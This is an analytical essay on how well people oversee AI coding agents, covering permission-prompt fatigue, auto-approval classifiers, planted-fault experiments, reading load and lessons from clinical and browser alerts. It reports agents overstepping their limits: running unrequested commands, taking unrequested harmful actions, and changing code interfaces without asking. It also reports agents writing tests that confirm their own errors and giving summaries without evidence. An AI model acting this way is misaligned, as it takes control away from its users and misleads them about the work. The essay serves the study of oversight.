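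According to RDEL, Sarkar studied output at Cursor's customers by comparing 24 organisations that had access to the platform when the agent became the default with eight that did not. Weekly code merges rose by 39%, and the rate at which teams reverted code did not change significantly over the next six months. Reverts do at least record faults, but only those that somebody noticed.

### What the reasons for interrupting imply

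Even if practice makes people interrupt more, they may not be catching more errors. If people caught errors only in the 32% of interruptions where they supplied context or corrections, the ceilings calculated earlier fall from 50% and 37.5% to 16% and 12%. This assumes that new and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons.

Removing approval prompts could by itself lead developers to interrupt an agent more often for being slow. A developer who approves every edit has something to do every few seconds and can stop the agent at any prompt. With auto-approval on, the same developer may wait ten minutes, lose patience and press the stop key. That would raise the interruption rate even though the developer isn't checking the code any more closely.

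Stopping the agent to take over is a better sign of oversight, because it shows that the user is at the keyboard and may go on to find a fault. In some corrections, users clearly catch a mistake. Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory document), saw the agent start running installation commands instead, stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

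How often users correct an agent also depends on the task. In the same Stanford data, users pushed back after 74% of messages about the visual interface of a website or app, far more often than average. One likely reason is that anyone can see when a button is in the wrong place. A developer who moved from designing an online shop's pages to calculating its refunds might push back less simply because the errors are harder to see, and the errors they missed could cost the shop more.

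### A study that would separate the two accounts

Anthropic has tried to compare harm directly, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of each session from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). At level 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

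These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm was across all sessions in each mode. If the systems had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions out of equal totals, there would have been 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Manual sessions may therefore contain more harm because people use manual approval for dangerous work.

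A decisive study would recruit people in their first week with an agent and follow them for a year, including those who stopped using it. Researchers could then track how each person's behavior changed and check whether the people who stopped had behaved differently from the start. At intervals, everyone would repeat some of the same tasks with the same version of the agent, so that researchers would not mistake the effects of harder work or better models for the effects of experience.

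The researchers would also plant faults at known rates. Anthropic's planted-command experiment did this safely for permission prompts by changing only the text on the screen, so approving a planted command ran nothing dangerous. Silent defects would need more care. The researchers could, for example, plant them in a copy of the project and repair it before anyone merged the code. The faults would have to be rare so that people didn't learn to expect them. With about 40 actions in a session, one planted fault per 1,000 actions means one every 25 sessions, and 200 users with 500 sessions each would meet 4,000 in total. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40% takes roughly 390 faults at each stage of experience by the usual statistical standards, and somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be similar. Participants should not learn which faults they missed until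 the end, because that feedback would train them.

A randomised trial would assign each person to start with either manual prompts or auto-approval. The analysis would keep people in their original group even if they later switched, because those who choose to switch may differ from those who don't. *Wink* shows that companies can run randomised trials on engineers at work. The trial could use measurements like those in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compares standing rules written by users, human approval of each action and automated review. For each, it records how much overreach was blocked, how many of the required actions went through, how many prompts appeared and how much time people spent intervening. Blocked overreach and completed actions need to be measured together, because a system that blocked everything would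 prevent overreach but also stop the required work.

Studies should report results both per action and per unit of harm, because one measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, nine that would each take an hour to fix and one that would take 91 hours. A user who catches only the nine small mistakes has a catch rate of 90% but prevents 9% of the harm, while a user who catches only the large one has a catch rate of 10% but prevents 91%. If experience teaches people where to look, they might move from the first pattern towards the second, and their catch rate would fall even though they were preventing more harm.

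| Change in the same people over time | If they learn where to look | If they stop looking |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approvals | Fall | Fall |
| Sound actions stopped | Fall | Fall |
| Trivial planted faults caught | May fall | Fall |
| Severe planted faults caught | Hold steady or rise | Fall |

Only the last row clearly separates the accounts. Researchers could start with the pilot in which Anthropic let three outside institutions study its usage data, but they would also need to follow individuals and change what appears on their screens. Participants would have to consent, and people who know that someone may plant faults will probably look harder, at least for the first few weeks, which would make the catch rates too high. The comparison between starting settings should be less affected, since both groups would have had the same warning.

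## Where experienced users put their attention

Usage records show how often people approve or stop an agent, but not what they look at the rest of the time. In five studies published in 2026, people who already work with agents described what they pay attention to.

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users for their 17 interviews, held in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on 18 interviews from the summer of 2026 and a follow-up survey of 115 practitioners, about 60% of whom had used AI assistants for more than a year. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the largest of the five studies. They had received 583 submissions but discarded most, mainly because people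 had rushed through the questions.

The other two studies came from attempts to build better tools. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports 40-minute interviews with 12 people who had used coding agents for over a year, including two product managers and two designers.

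All five rely on what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking experiment in which the way reviewers read code labelled as AI-written didn't match how they said they would treat it.

### Limits set in advance

Some users do much of their oversight before the agent starts. They change its settings, list commands it must never run, or maintain a file of standing instructions about the project. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "a priori control" and found that what people restrict depends on the failures they have met or can imagine. A developer whose agent once deleted a database table will probably write a rule about deletion. That rule won't help if the agent counts cancelled orders as refunds, because the agent is allowed to make every edit involved in that mistake.

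The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access but set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. They also considered whether a request fitted the task. Standing rules work much better for setting access limits than for judging that fit. The same command to delete a file can be normal when the developer has asked for a clean-up and alarming when they have asked for a new line on a statement.

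*Let the Agent Do It?*, mentioned earlier, provides some experimental evidence of this weakness. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the standing rules they wrote blocked less overreach than either human approval or automated review.

Agents also may not follow written instructions. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code two small programming tasks and an instruction file with a cautious developer's preferences. An AI judge decided that four of the 11 file changes needed the developer's input. Claude Code asked about two. It made two changes to function signatures (the inputs and outputs that other code depends on) without asking, although the file told it to raise such changes. Hedwig, the researchers' own agent, learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask and applies the result in software outside the model. It asked about all four, and about two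 others that needed no input. Eleven changes are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show why an instruction in a file gives less protection than a block the model cannot override. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on neither instruction files nor blocks. They steered the agent mainly through their prompts, and several felt they had little control over how it worked.

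### Plans and milestones

The same developers put much of their effort into planning. They agreed on a design with the agent, split the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the central lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. A person reviewing a plan looks at the structure of the solution, such as its components and how data moves between them.

Five of the 17 then checked the result less closely if the plan looked right, because they assumed the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Reviewing this way misses any departure from the plan and any decisions the plan left open. A plan to "show refunds on monthly statements" may not cover a customer who returns one item out of three. The agent then has to choose what to do, and may choose inconsistently. Another developer described agents making an important technical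 decision in one part of a project, then forgetting it hours later and making a different one elsewhere.

Checking at milestones can help the user notice such drift before the end. Eleven of the 21 engineers in Shukla and colleagues' survey preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey didn't record how often anyone actually checked. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review, which a milestone check can miss as easily as a final one.

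How much users learn from a milestone check also depends on who describes the progress. The people Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the agent had broken down the task and which tools it had used, but they doubted the agent's own summaries, which often gave no evidence for the work described. Most reviewed the work after completion, while others followed intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or high-risk. They also disliked their options when they spotted a problem partway through. Letting the agent continue could spread the error, while restarting threw away sound work, so a user who expects that loss has a reason to wait before stepping in.

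### Tests in place of reading

Developers often rely on passing tests instead of reading the code. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he has the agent run the tests and show him the results because they are easier to review than the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the code as a black box.

A user who checks an agent's code by running tests looks at a list of passes and failures, and perhaps at the tests themselves. A failed test helps the user find the code that needs reading, but it also draws attention away from defects that the tests don't catch. Such defects are easier to miss when the agent also writes the tests. If the agent mistakenly treats cancelled orders as refunds, it may write code that counts them in the refund total and a test that expects the same wrong total. The test will pass, and the user will trust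 the total more than before.

A few people look for a second opinion instead. One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more when both gave it. Comparing the answers can expose a mistake that only one agent makes, but an ambiguous instruction may lead both to the same mistake.

### The finished change and the actions behind it

Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. A typical reviewer opens a view of the changed lines, gets an overall impression, goes to the most important parts and then works through smaller details. How much they read depends heavily on the job. One developer working on software that other teams depend on said he reads and approves every line, because colleagues rely on him to know how it works. Another, who builds prototypes for demonstrations, is happy with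 "letting the agent just run wild."

Between these extremes, people skim. One person looks at the names and inputs of new functions and asks whether each function is needed. Another asks the agent to draw a diagram of how data flows through a large change. Both methods are good for finding missing or unnecessary components, but neither would reveal a wrong condition inside a function that is needed.

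Reading every line also has limits. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and they had to reread it after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. Some also reviewed code they weren't well qualified to judge. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

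Even an expert who reads every line of an agent's code can miss harmful actions, because a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password may leave no trace there. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the same developers how they check both the agent's code and its actions. Of those who said they read most or all of the code carefully, 61% also said they frequently let some type of action through without examining it closely. This measure is broad, since it includes someone who does this for a single harmless type of request and examines everything else. Still, it shows that how carefully developers read the code is a poor guide to how carefully they check the actions.

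Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Still, the finding suggests that not knowing the risks isn't the only reason people approve carelessly.

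The autonomy people granted varied much more between developers than between activities. If users directed their attention mainly by risk, one would expect larger differences between activities. However, activities are a coarse measure of risk, because "fixing bugs" might mean correcting a spelling mistake on a web page or an error in how a shop charges its customers.

### What changes with several agents

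These practices take time, which people who run several agents have to divide among the agents. The most detailed account of this comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combined internal usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. It reported that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees.

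The six-to-one ratio compares agent hours with employee hours, so it does not mean that each employee was watching six agents. Park (2026) defines both terms in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean-language summary of the study. Agent hours cover only sessions that employees started themselves, and they add together the time of any subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to work on parts of a task. They include the time when the model or its tools are running and leave out waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week. Six to one therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week, which could be six agents running throughout the working day, one session with six subagents, or between one and two agents running around the clock. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one.

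These figures exclude fully autonomous agents. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the combined hours of autonomous and employee-directed agents first exceeded staff hours in March 2026. Because the March figure includes autonomous agents, it is not directly comparable with the August figure.

The agent spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The title quotes one employee's description of the job. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents can produce.

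If an agent works for *w* minutes before its user has to spend *r* minutes checking the work and replying, one person can keep 1 + *w*/*r* agents going without any of them queuing. Beyond that number, the user becomes the bottleneck. If *w* is five minutes and *r* is two and a half, the limit is three agents. With ten agents, the user needs 25 minutes to check and reply to them all, so each agent works for five minutes and waits for 20, or 80% of the time. The user could eliminate the queue by cutting each check from two and a half minutes to about 33 seconds.

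The 80% figure doesn't measure how closely people were checking. It fits both a user who is fully occupied with ten agents and a user with one agent who comes back to it after 20 minutes. A long queue may be a good sign for oversight, because a waiting agent does no damage and its user has not yet rushed the check. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company that treats idle agents as waste gives its staff a reason to choose the 33-second check.

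A user who runs ten agents instead of one must also decide which to answer first and remember what each was doing. The agents give little help with this. One engineer in Anthropic's study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, connects this complaint to an older idea from safety research that automation makes a good teammate only if it can judge what the people around it are busy with.

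Another, less obvious drawback is that a queue of requests directs the user's attention to agents that have detected that they need help. An agent that misunderstands the refund rules without detecting its mistake won't join the queue, so its user may not look at its work until it is finished.

### When nobody can read it all

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They counted the tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, in the output of interactive sessions, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that rate, a person reads about 333 tokens a minute, or 20,000 an hour. One person therefore can't read more than 800,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, even without interruptions.

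Hochstein gives the study's results by department. The last two columns below follow from the same assumptions, with one working day a week set aside for reading:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Tokens per week | Share readable in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 | 19% |
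| Engineering and research | 424 | 8,480,000 | 1.9% |

In marketing, reading everything an employee's agents produce would take 30% of the employee's week. In finance, the output is slightly more than one person could read full time. In engineering and research, keeping up with one employee's agents would take more than ten full-time readers.

These figures probably overstate how much people need to read, because agents produce drafts, abandoned attempts and running commentary that no one has to examine. But the conclusion for engineers would hold even if nine-tenths of their agents' output were disposable, because reading the rest would still take 42 hours a week. The figures also assume the speed of someone reading ordinary prose once. Someone who has to understand unfamiliar code and reread it after each correction will be slower.

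When an engineer can read only 1.9% of the output, or about one word in 53, what they choose to read matters far more than how thorough they would like to be. If they chose at random, they would come across about 2% of the faults. If half of the serious faults lay in a small, recognisable part of the work, such as the code that handles payments, they could read that part and have a chance of catching those faults.

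### Managing the checks

Anthropic's employees responded partly by building systems to do some of the oversight. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which covers planning and review for other agents, dashboards that monitor agents' progress, reusable instructions for Claude, and documents about how to work with it. Hochstein lists examples from the study, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews of agents, and one agent checking another's output.

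Meta-work, or managing agents rather than doing the work itself, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. According to Park, an automated classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries into these two categories. The figure is a share of sessions, though Hochstein describes it as a share of working time. A ten-minute session about a dashboard counts as much as a day-long session about a new product. Meta-work also includes efforts to get more out of agents, not just to check them, so the increase doesn't show that time spent on oversight doubled.

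Someone who supervises through a dashboard sees what its designer chose to measure, such as failed runs, test results or stalled agents. The refund error would appear on the dashboard only if somebody had thought to compare the statements with the shop's payment records. Rules written in advance have the same weakness, since they also depend on someone foreseeing the type of failure.

### Choosing to check less, and having to

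People who check less may have decided that a closer look isn't worth the effort, or they may have more work than they can examine. A developer who lets an agent run freely on a demonstration could read the code but chooses not to, because little depends on it. An engineer whose agents produce 424 hours of reading a week can't read it all.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described varying their scrutiny with the importance of the task, the consequences of an action, and time pressure. The first two are reasons for choosing where to look, but time pressure can reduce scrutiny of an important task as easily as of a trivial one.

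The boundary between choice and necessity is not always clear, because users decide how many agents to start. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", so he began writing detailed specifications for the agent to follow. He chose to write specifications, but the need for speed may have come from his employer. An Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and to use Claude for everything. Workers under that pressure can still decide what to read first, but they have less control over how much they leave unread.

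Checking less may not free up people's attention, either. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that agents had lightened their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. Wu and colleagues also asked what would make the developers give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses involved making agents' actions bounded, observable or reversible. Those conditions would make it safer to leave work unread, because a mistake would do less damage or be easier to find and undo.

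Giving people fewer agents or more time would help show whether they review less by choice or because they have too much to read. Those who had chosen to skip unimportant work would still skip most of it, while those overwhelmed by volume would start reading more. Another test would be whether people keep reviewing the riskiest work as output grows. If a developer goes from two agents to ten and still reads every change to the refund calculation, they are reviewing other work less so they can keep checking the changes that matter most. If they also read fewer of the refund changes, the amount of work has begun to determine what they review.

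Anthropic's study offers a partial check on the consequences. By Park's account, engineers' output of code changes rose to about five times its December 2025 level. The study compared code that agents wrote with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The two were equally likely to be deleted or reverted. That is reassuring about faults serious enough to be noticed and removed. But engineers who can't read most of what their agents produce will notice fewer faults, and the comparison doesn't capture errors that nobody discovers.

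## Why people stop reading repeated approval requests

Many users stop reading permission prompts, even though the prompts are usually only a line or two long. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

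### Habituation and learned dismissal

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it as an automatic process in which the brain forms a mental model of a warning on first sight and compares later warnings with it. If a new warning looks similar, people give it less attention without deciding to. A developer who has habituated to permission prompts may look straight at one and not notice that the command is different.

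Learned dismissal is a reasonable inference from experience. A developer who has approved 300 harmless prompts concludes that the next one is probably harmless too and isn't worth the time to read. They could still read it, and would if something suggested that the risk had gone up.

Both processes lead to quick approvals, and both can grow with experience, but different changes should reverse them:

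| Change | If people have habituated | If people have learned to dismiss prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A few days without prompts | Attention partly returns | Little effect |
| Prompts that vary in appearance | Attention returns | Little effect once people see that only the look has changed |
| Fewer useless prompts | Attention lasts longer, because there is less repetition | Attention returns as people find that the remaining prompts matter |

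"Alert fatigue" is the common name for declining attention to alerts that are numerous and mostly unimportant. It doesn't always involve feeling tired. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of a poor alert system, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

Agent users' descriptions of their own behavior sound more like learned dismissal than habituation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of users said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But people can't reliably report habituation, because it happens without their noticing. Selective reading also works only if people can spot a risky request at a glance, and habituation would weaken that ability.

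### How often a prompt signals real danger

How reasonable it is to dismiss a prompt depends on how many prompts are about something dangerous. Let *b* again be the base rate of dangerous actions. Let *H* now be the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt, and *F* the share of sound actions that trigger one. Then:

share of prompts that are real = *bH* / [*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the agent asks about everything, *H* and *F* are both 100%, and one prompt in 1,000 is real. A filter can improve on this. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the automated permission check in auto mode, which works in two stages. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a second, slower stage had re-examined whatever the first had flagged, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. Auto mode normally blocks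 the actions it flags, but the same rates show what would happen if it asked the user about them instead. For a million actions, the results would be:

| The user gets a prompt | Dangerous actions prompted (of 1,000) | Sound actions prompted (of 999,000) | Share of prompts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every action | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| When the first stage flags an action | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
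| When both stages flag it | 830 | 3,996 | 17.2% |

The first stage alone catches 93% of the dangerous actions, but users would see about 91 false alarms for every real one because safe actions are so much more common. With both stages, about one prompt in six is for a dangerous action, but 170 dangerous actions (17%) go ahead without a prompt. That miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases.

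Reading approval requests also takes time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide on a conventional approval prompt, and refused 45% of the unsafe requests. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user working at that speed would spend about four and a half hours on 1,000 prompts, and about ten hours for each dangerous action caught. A user who approves every prompt without reading it will be right 999 times out of 1,000, so experience will mostly reinforce the habit.

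### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's check blocked 937 of them (89%).

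The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. If the testers' rate fell steadily in between, at most about 300 of them saw the planted command that late, and the 5% figure would represent at most about 15 refusals.

Anthropic also reports that the software blocked 800 commands a tester approved, while testers refused only six the software allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. The testers therefore caught about 5% of the 116 commands the software missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people clicking through prompts would have added very little as a backup.

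The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, ordinary tiredness, and learned dismissal, where each harmless prompt gave the testers another reason to expect the next to be harmless. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each tester saw only one planted command.

The testers' poor performance early in a session is more striking than the later decline. Even then, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most would have got through without any loss of attention. Some habituation may already have set in. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop in visual processing on the second exposure to a warning. Testers may also have brought habits from other software.

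Another possibility is that people read the prompts but can't tell what they are approving. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this. Its 80 volunteers each judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so long repetition and the rarity of unsafe requests are unlikely to explain their mistakes. One unsafe request was to send a file to an approved auditor, although the agent had built the file from data that the user had said not to share. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43% when the prompt showed exactly what the action would do, 33% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and 24% when it also summarised the combined effect. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

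Approval of sound requests fell only from 92% to 86%. Sensitivity (*d′*), a signal detection measure of how well people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. The extra information therefore made people better at telling the two apart, as well as more willing to refuse. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only 20 people and no analysis plan was registered in advance.

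People also did better than Anthropic's testers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant:

| Study | Requests per person | Bad requests | Catch rate with ordinary approval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | One | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 | Six | 45% |
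| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 18 | Seven | 59.6% |

People caught a far higher share of bad requests in the two studies where these were common than in Anthropic's, where each person saw only one. Learned dismissal predicts this difference, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and kinds of request. The kind of request can evidently matter as much as how common bad requests are. In the simulated assistant study, 88% of those asked to approve every action let the agent phone an airport, which it had not been told to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

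### How far the result applies

Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 80% of participants clicked past a Firefox security warning. In ordinary use, people clicked past a similar warning 33% of the time. In the exit survey, 46% of the laboratory participants said they continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Some of the gap may reflect changes to the warning's wording, but developers protecting their own code would probably do better than 13.6%.

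The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. That could have made them more careful, or made them hurry through the prompts to do well on the coding task they thought was the test. It is also unclear how experienced they were, because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers while its chart caption calls them developers.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The headline number is still probably accurate, because Anthropic recorded the approvals and refusals of plainly dangerous commands are easy to count. But the comparison is incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the software stopped safe commands in this experiment. It also compares auto mode with people who click through prompts. Anthropic wrote in its March article that for someone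 who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

The article doesn't say whether Anthropic chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command. If the timing depended on how the session went, people who clicked quickly might have passed 50 prompts before the planted one appeared, while careful readers met it sooner. If careful testers caught 30% of the commands and hasty ones caught 2%, however many prompts they had seen, a group that was 54% careful would catch about 17%, and one that was 11% careful would catch about 5%. The catch rate would fall without anyone becoming less attentive. This would require a large change in the mix of testers, so it is unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it could explain part of it. The software's block rate stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise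 as dangerous.

Even a real decline within a session is weak evidence about what happens over months of use. If people were just tired, they might start the next morning back at 17%. If they had habituated, they might recover partly overnight and then lose attention again. If they had learned that prompts rarely matter, their inattention could last until something went wrong. All three would produce the same curve on the first day but different curves after six months, so researchers can't distinguish them by testing each person once.

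### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

Figures from real use are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

Users may have been reading less, or the agent may have been proposing fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of users still seeing prompts had probably changed too, because auto mode became available in March. For example, half the prompts in March might have gone to users who refused 11% of them, and half to users who refused 3%. If the first group then switched to auto mode, the approval rate would rise from 93% to 97% without anyone changing how they answered. Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated either figure, or whether both cover the same kinds of prompts and users.

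Neither rate is broken down by tenure, so the rise doesn't show that individuals approve more as they gain experience. The rates also don't measure how many dangerous commands users caught.

### Clinical alerts

Researchers have studied this problem for much longer in hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them about vaccinations and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The study tested two explanations against each other. The first is overload, where clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters, especially when much of it is useless. The second is desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, much as in habituation.

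The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which counts against general busyness as the cause.

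To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Late in the season, more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere.

These results favour overload and learned dismissal over habituation, though less decisively than they first seem to. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have habituated to the format long before the six new ones arrived. A new reminder in a familiar box might therefore get little attention from the first day, rather than getting more at first and less over time. Repeated reminders were also likely to be uninformative, so it is hard to tell whether clinicians were responding to the repetition or to the lack of useful information. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether individual overrides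 were mistakes, so their results measure how often clinicians accepted reminders, which is closer to an approval rate than to a catch rate.

One study found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But the evidence on desensitisation is mixed, even within medicine.

Recent reviews mostly confirm that too many alerts cause problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and four mixed, and several linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses. Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per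 shift reported losing more vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and harder shifts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the alerts caused the difference.

### Warnings in browsers and on phones

Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during May and June 2013. Warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites were almost always correct, and people clicked past 7% to 23% of them, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Browsers also show a warning when they can't verify a website's identity. This can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the server badly. People clicked past 33% of those warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

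People thus paid more attention to the warnings that were more often right, as learned dismissal predicts. The figures also show that people don't ignore every security message. Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site when warned but visits another nine times. That person clicks past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

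Within Chrome, people were quickest to dismiss the warnings they saw most often. Certificates from an unrecognised issuer caused 56% of the identity warnings, and people clicked past 82% of those, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and people clicked past 57% of those, half of them within about 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But an unrecognised issuer produces a warning on every visit to the same site, so people may also have had better reason to expect a false alarm. Response time would also be useful to measure for coding agents, because an approval given in half a second is stronger evidence that nobody read the prompt than a high approval rate is.

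Controlled online experiments come closer to isolating the effect of repetition. In one that Vance and colleagues review, people saw a dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its contents changed. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third. Both results closely resemble what happened to Anthropic's testers, but selection is a less likely explanation here because the researchers set how often people saw the box.

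In the first experiment by Vance and colleagues, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day over five days and rated the severity of security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied with a red background, a symbol or an animation. Brain activity and eye movements both showed attention falling within each session and across the week. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and by the fifth day the brain scans showed no significant recovery.

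In the second experiment, 102 students chose and installed apps every weekday for three weeks from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. Some students saw warnings that always looked the same, and others saw warnings that varied in appearance. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% for students whose warnings stayed the same and 76% for those whose warnings varied.

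This is the best evidence that habituation affects what people do as well as where they look. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so they were hardly overloaded. More than a third of the warnings involved a risky permission, so risky requests weren't rare. Varying the warnings' appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline, even though it gave students no new information about the risk. Because the apps were safe, the students may also have learned that ignoring a warning had no bad consequences, which could explain why even the varied warnings lost some of their effect.

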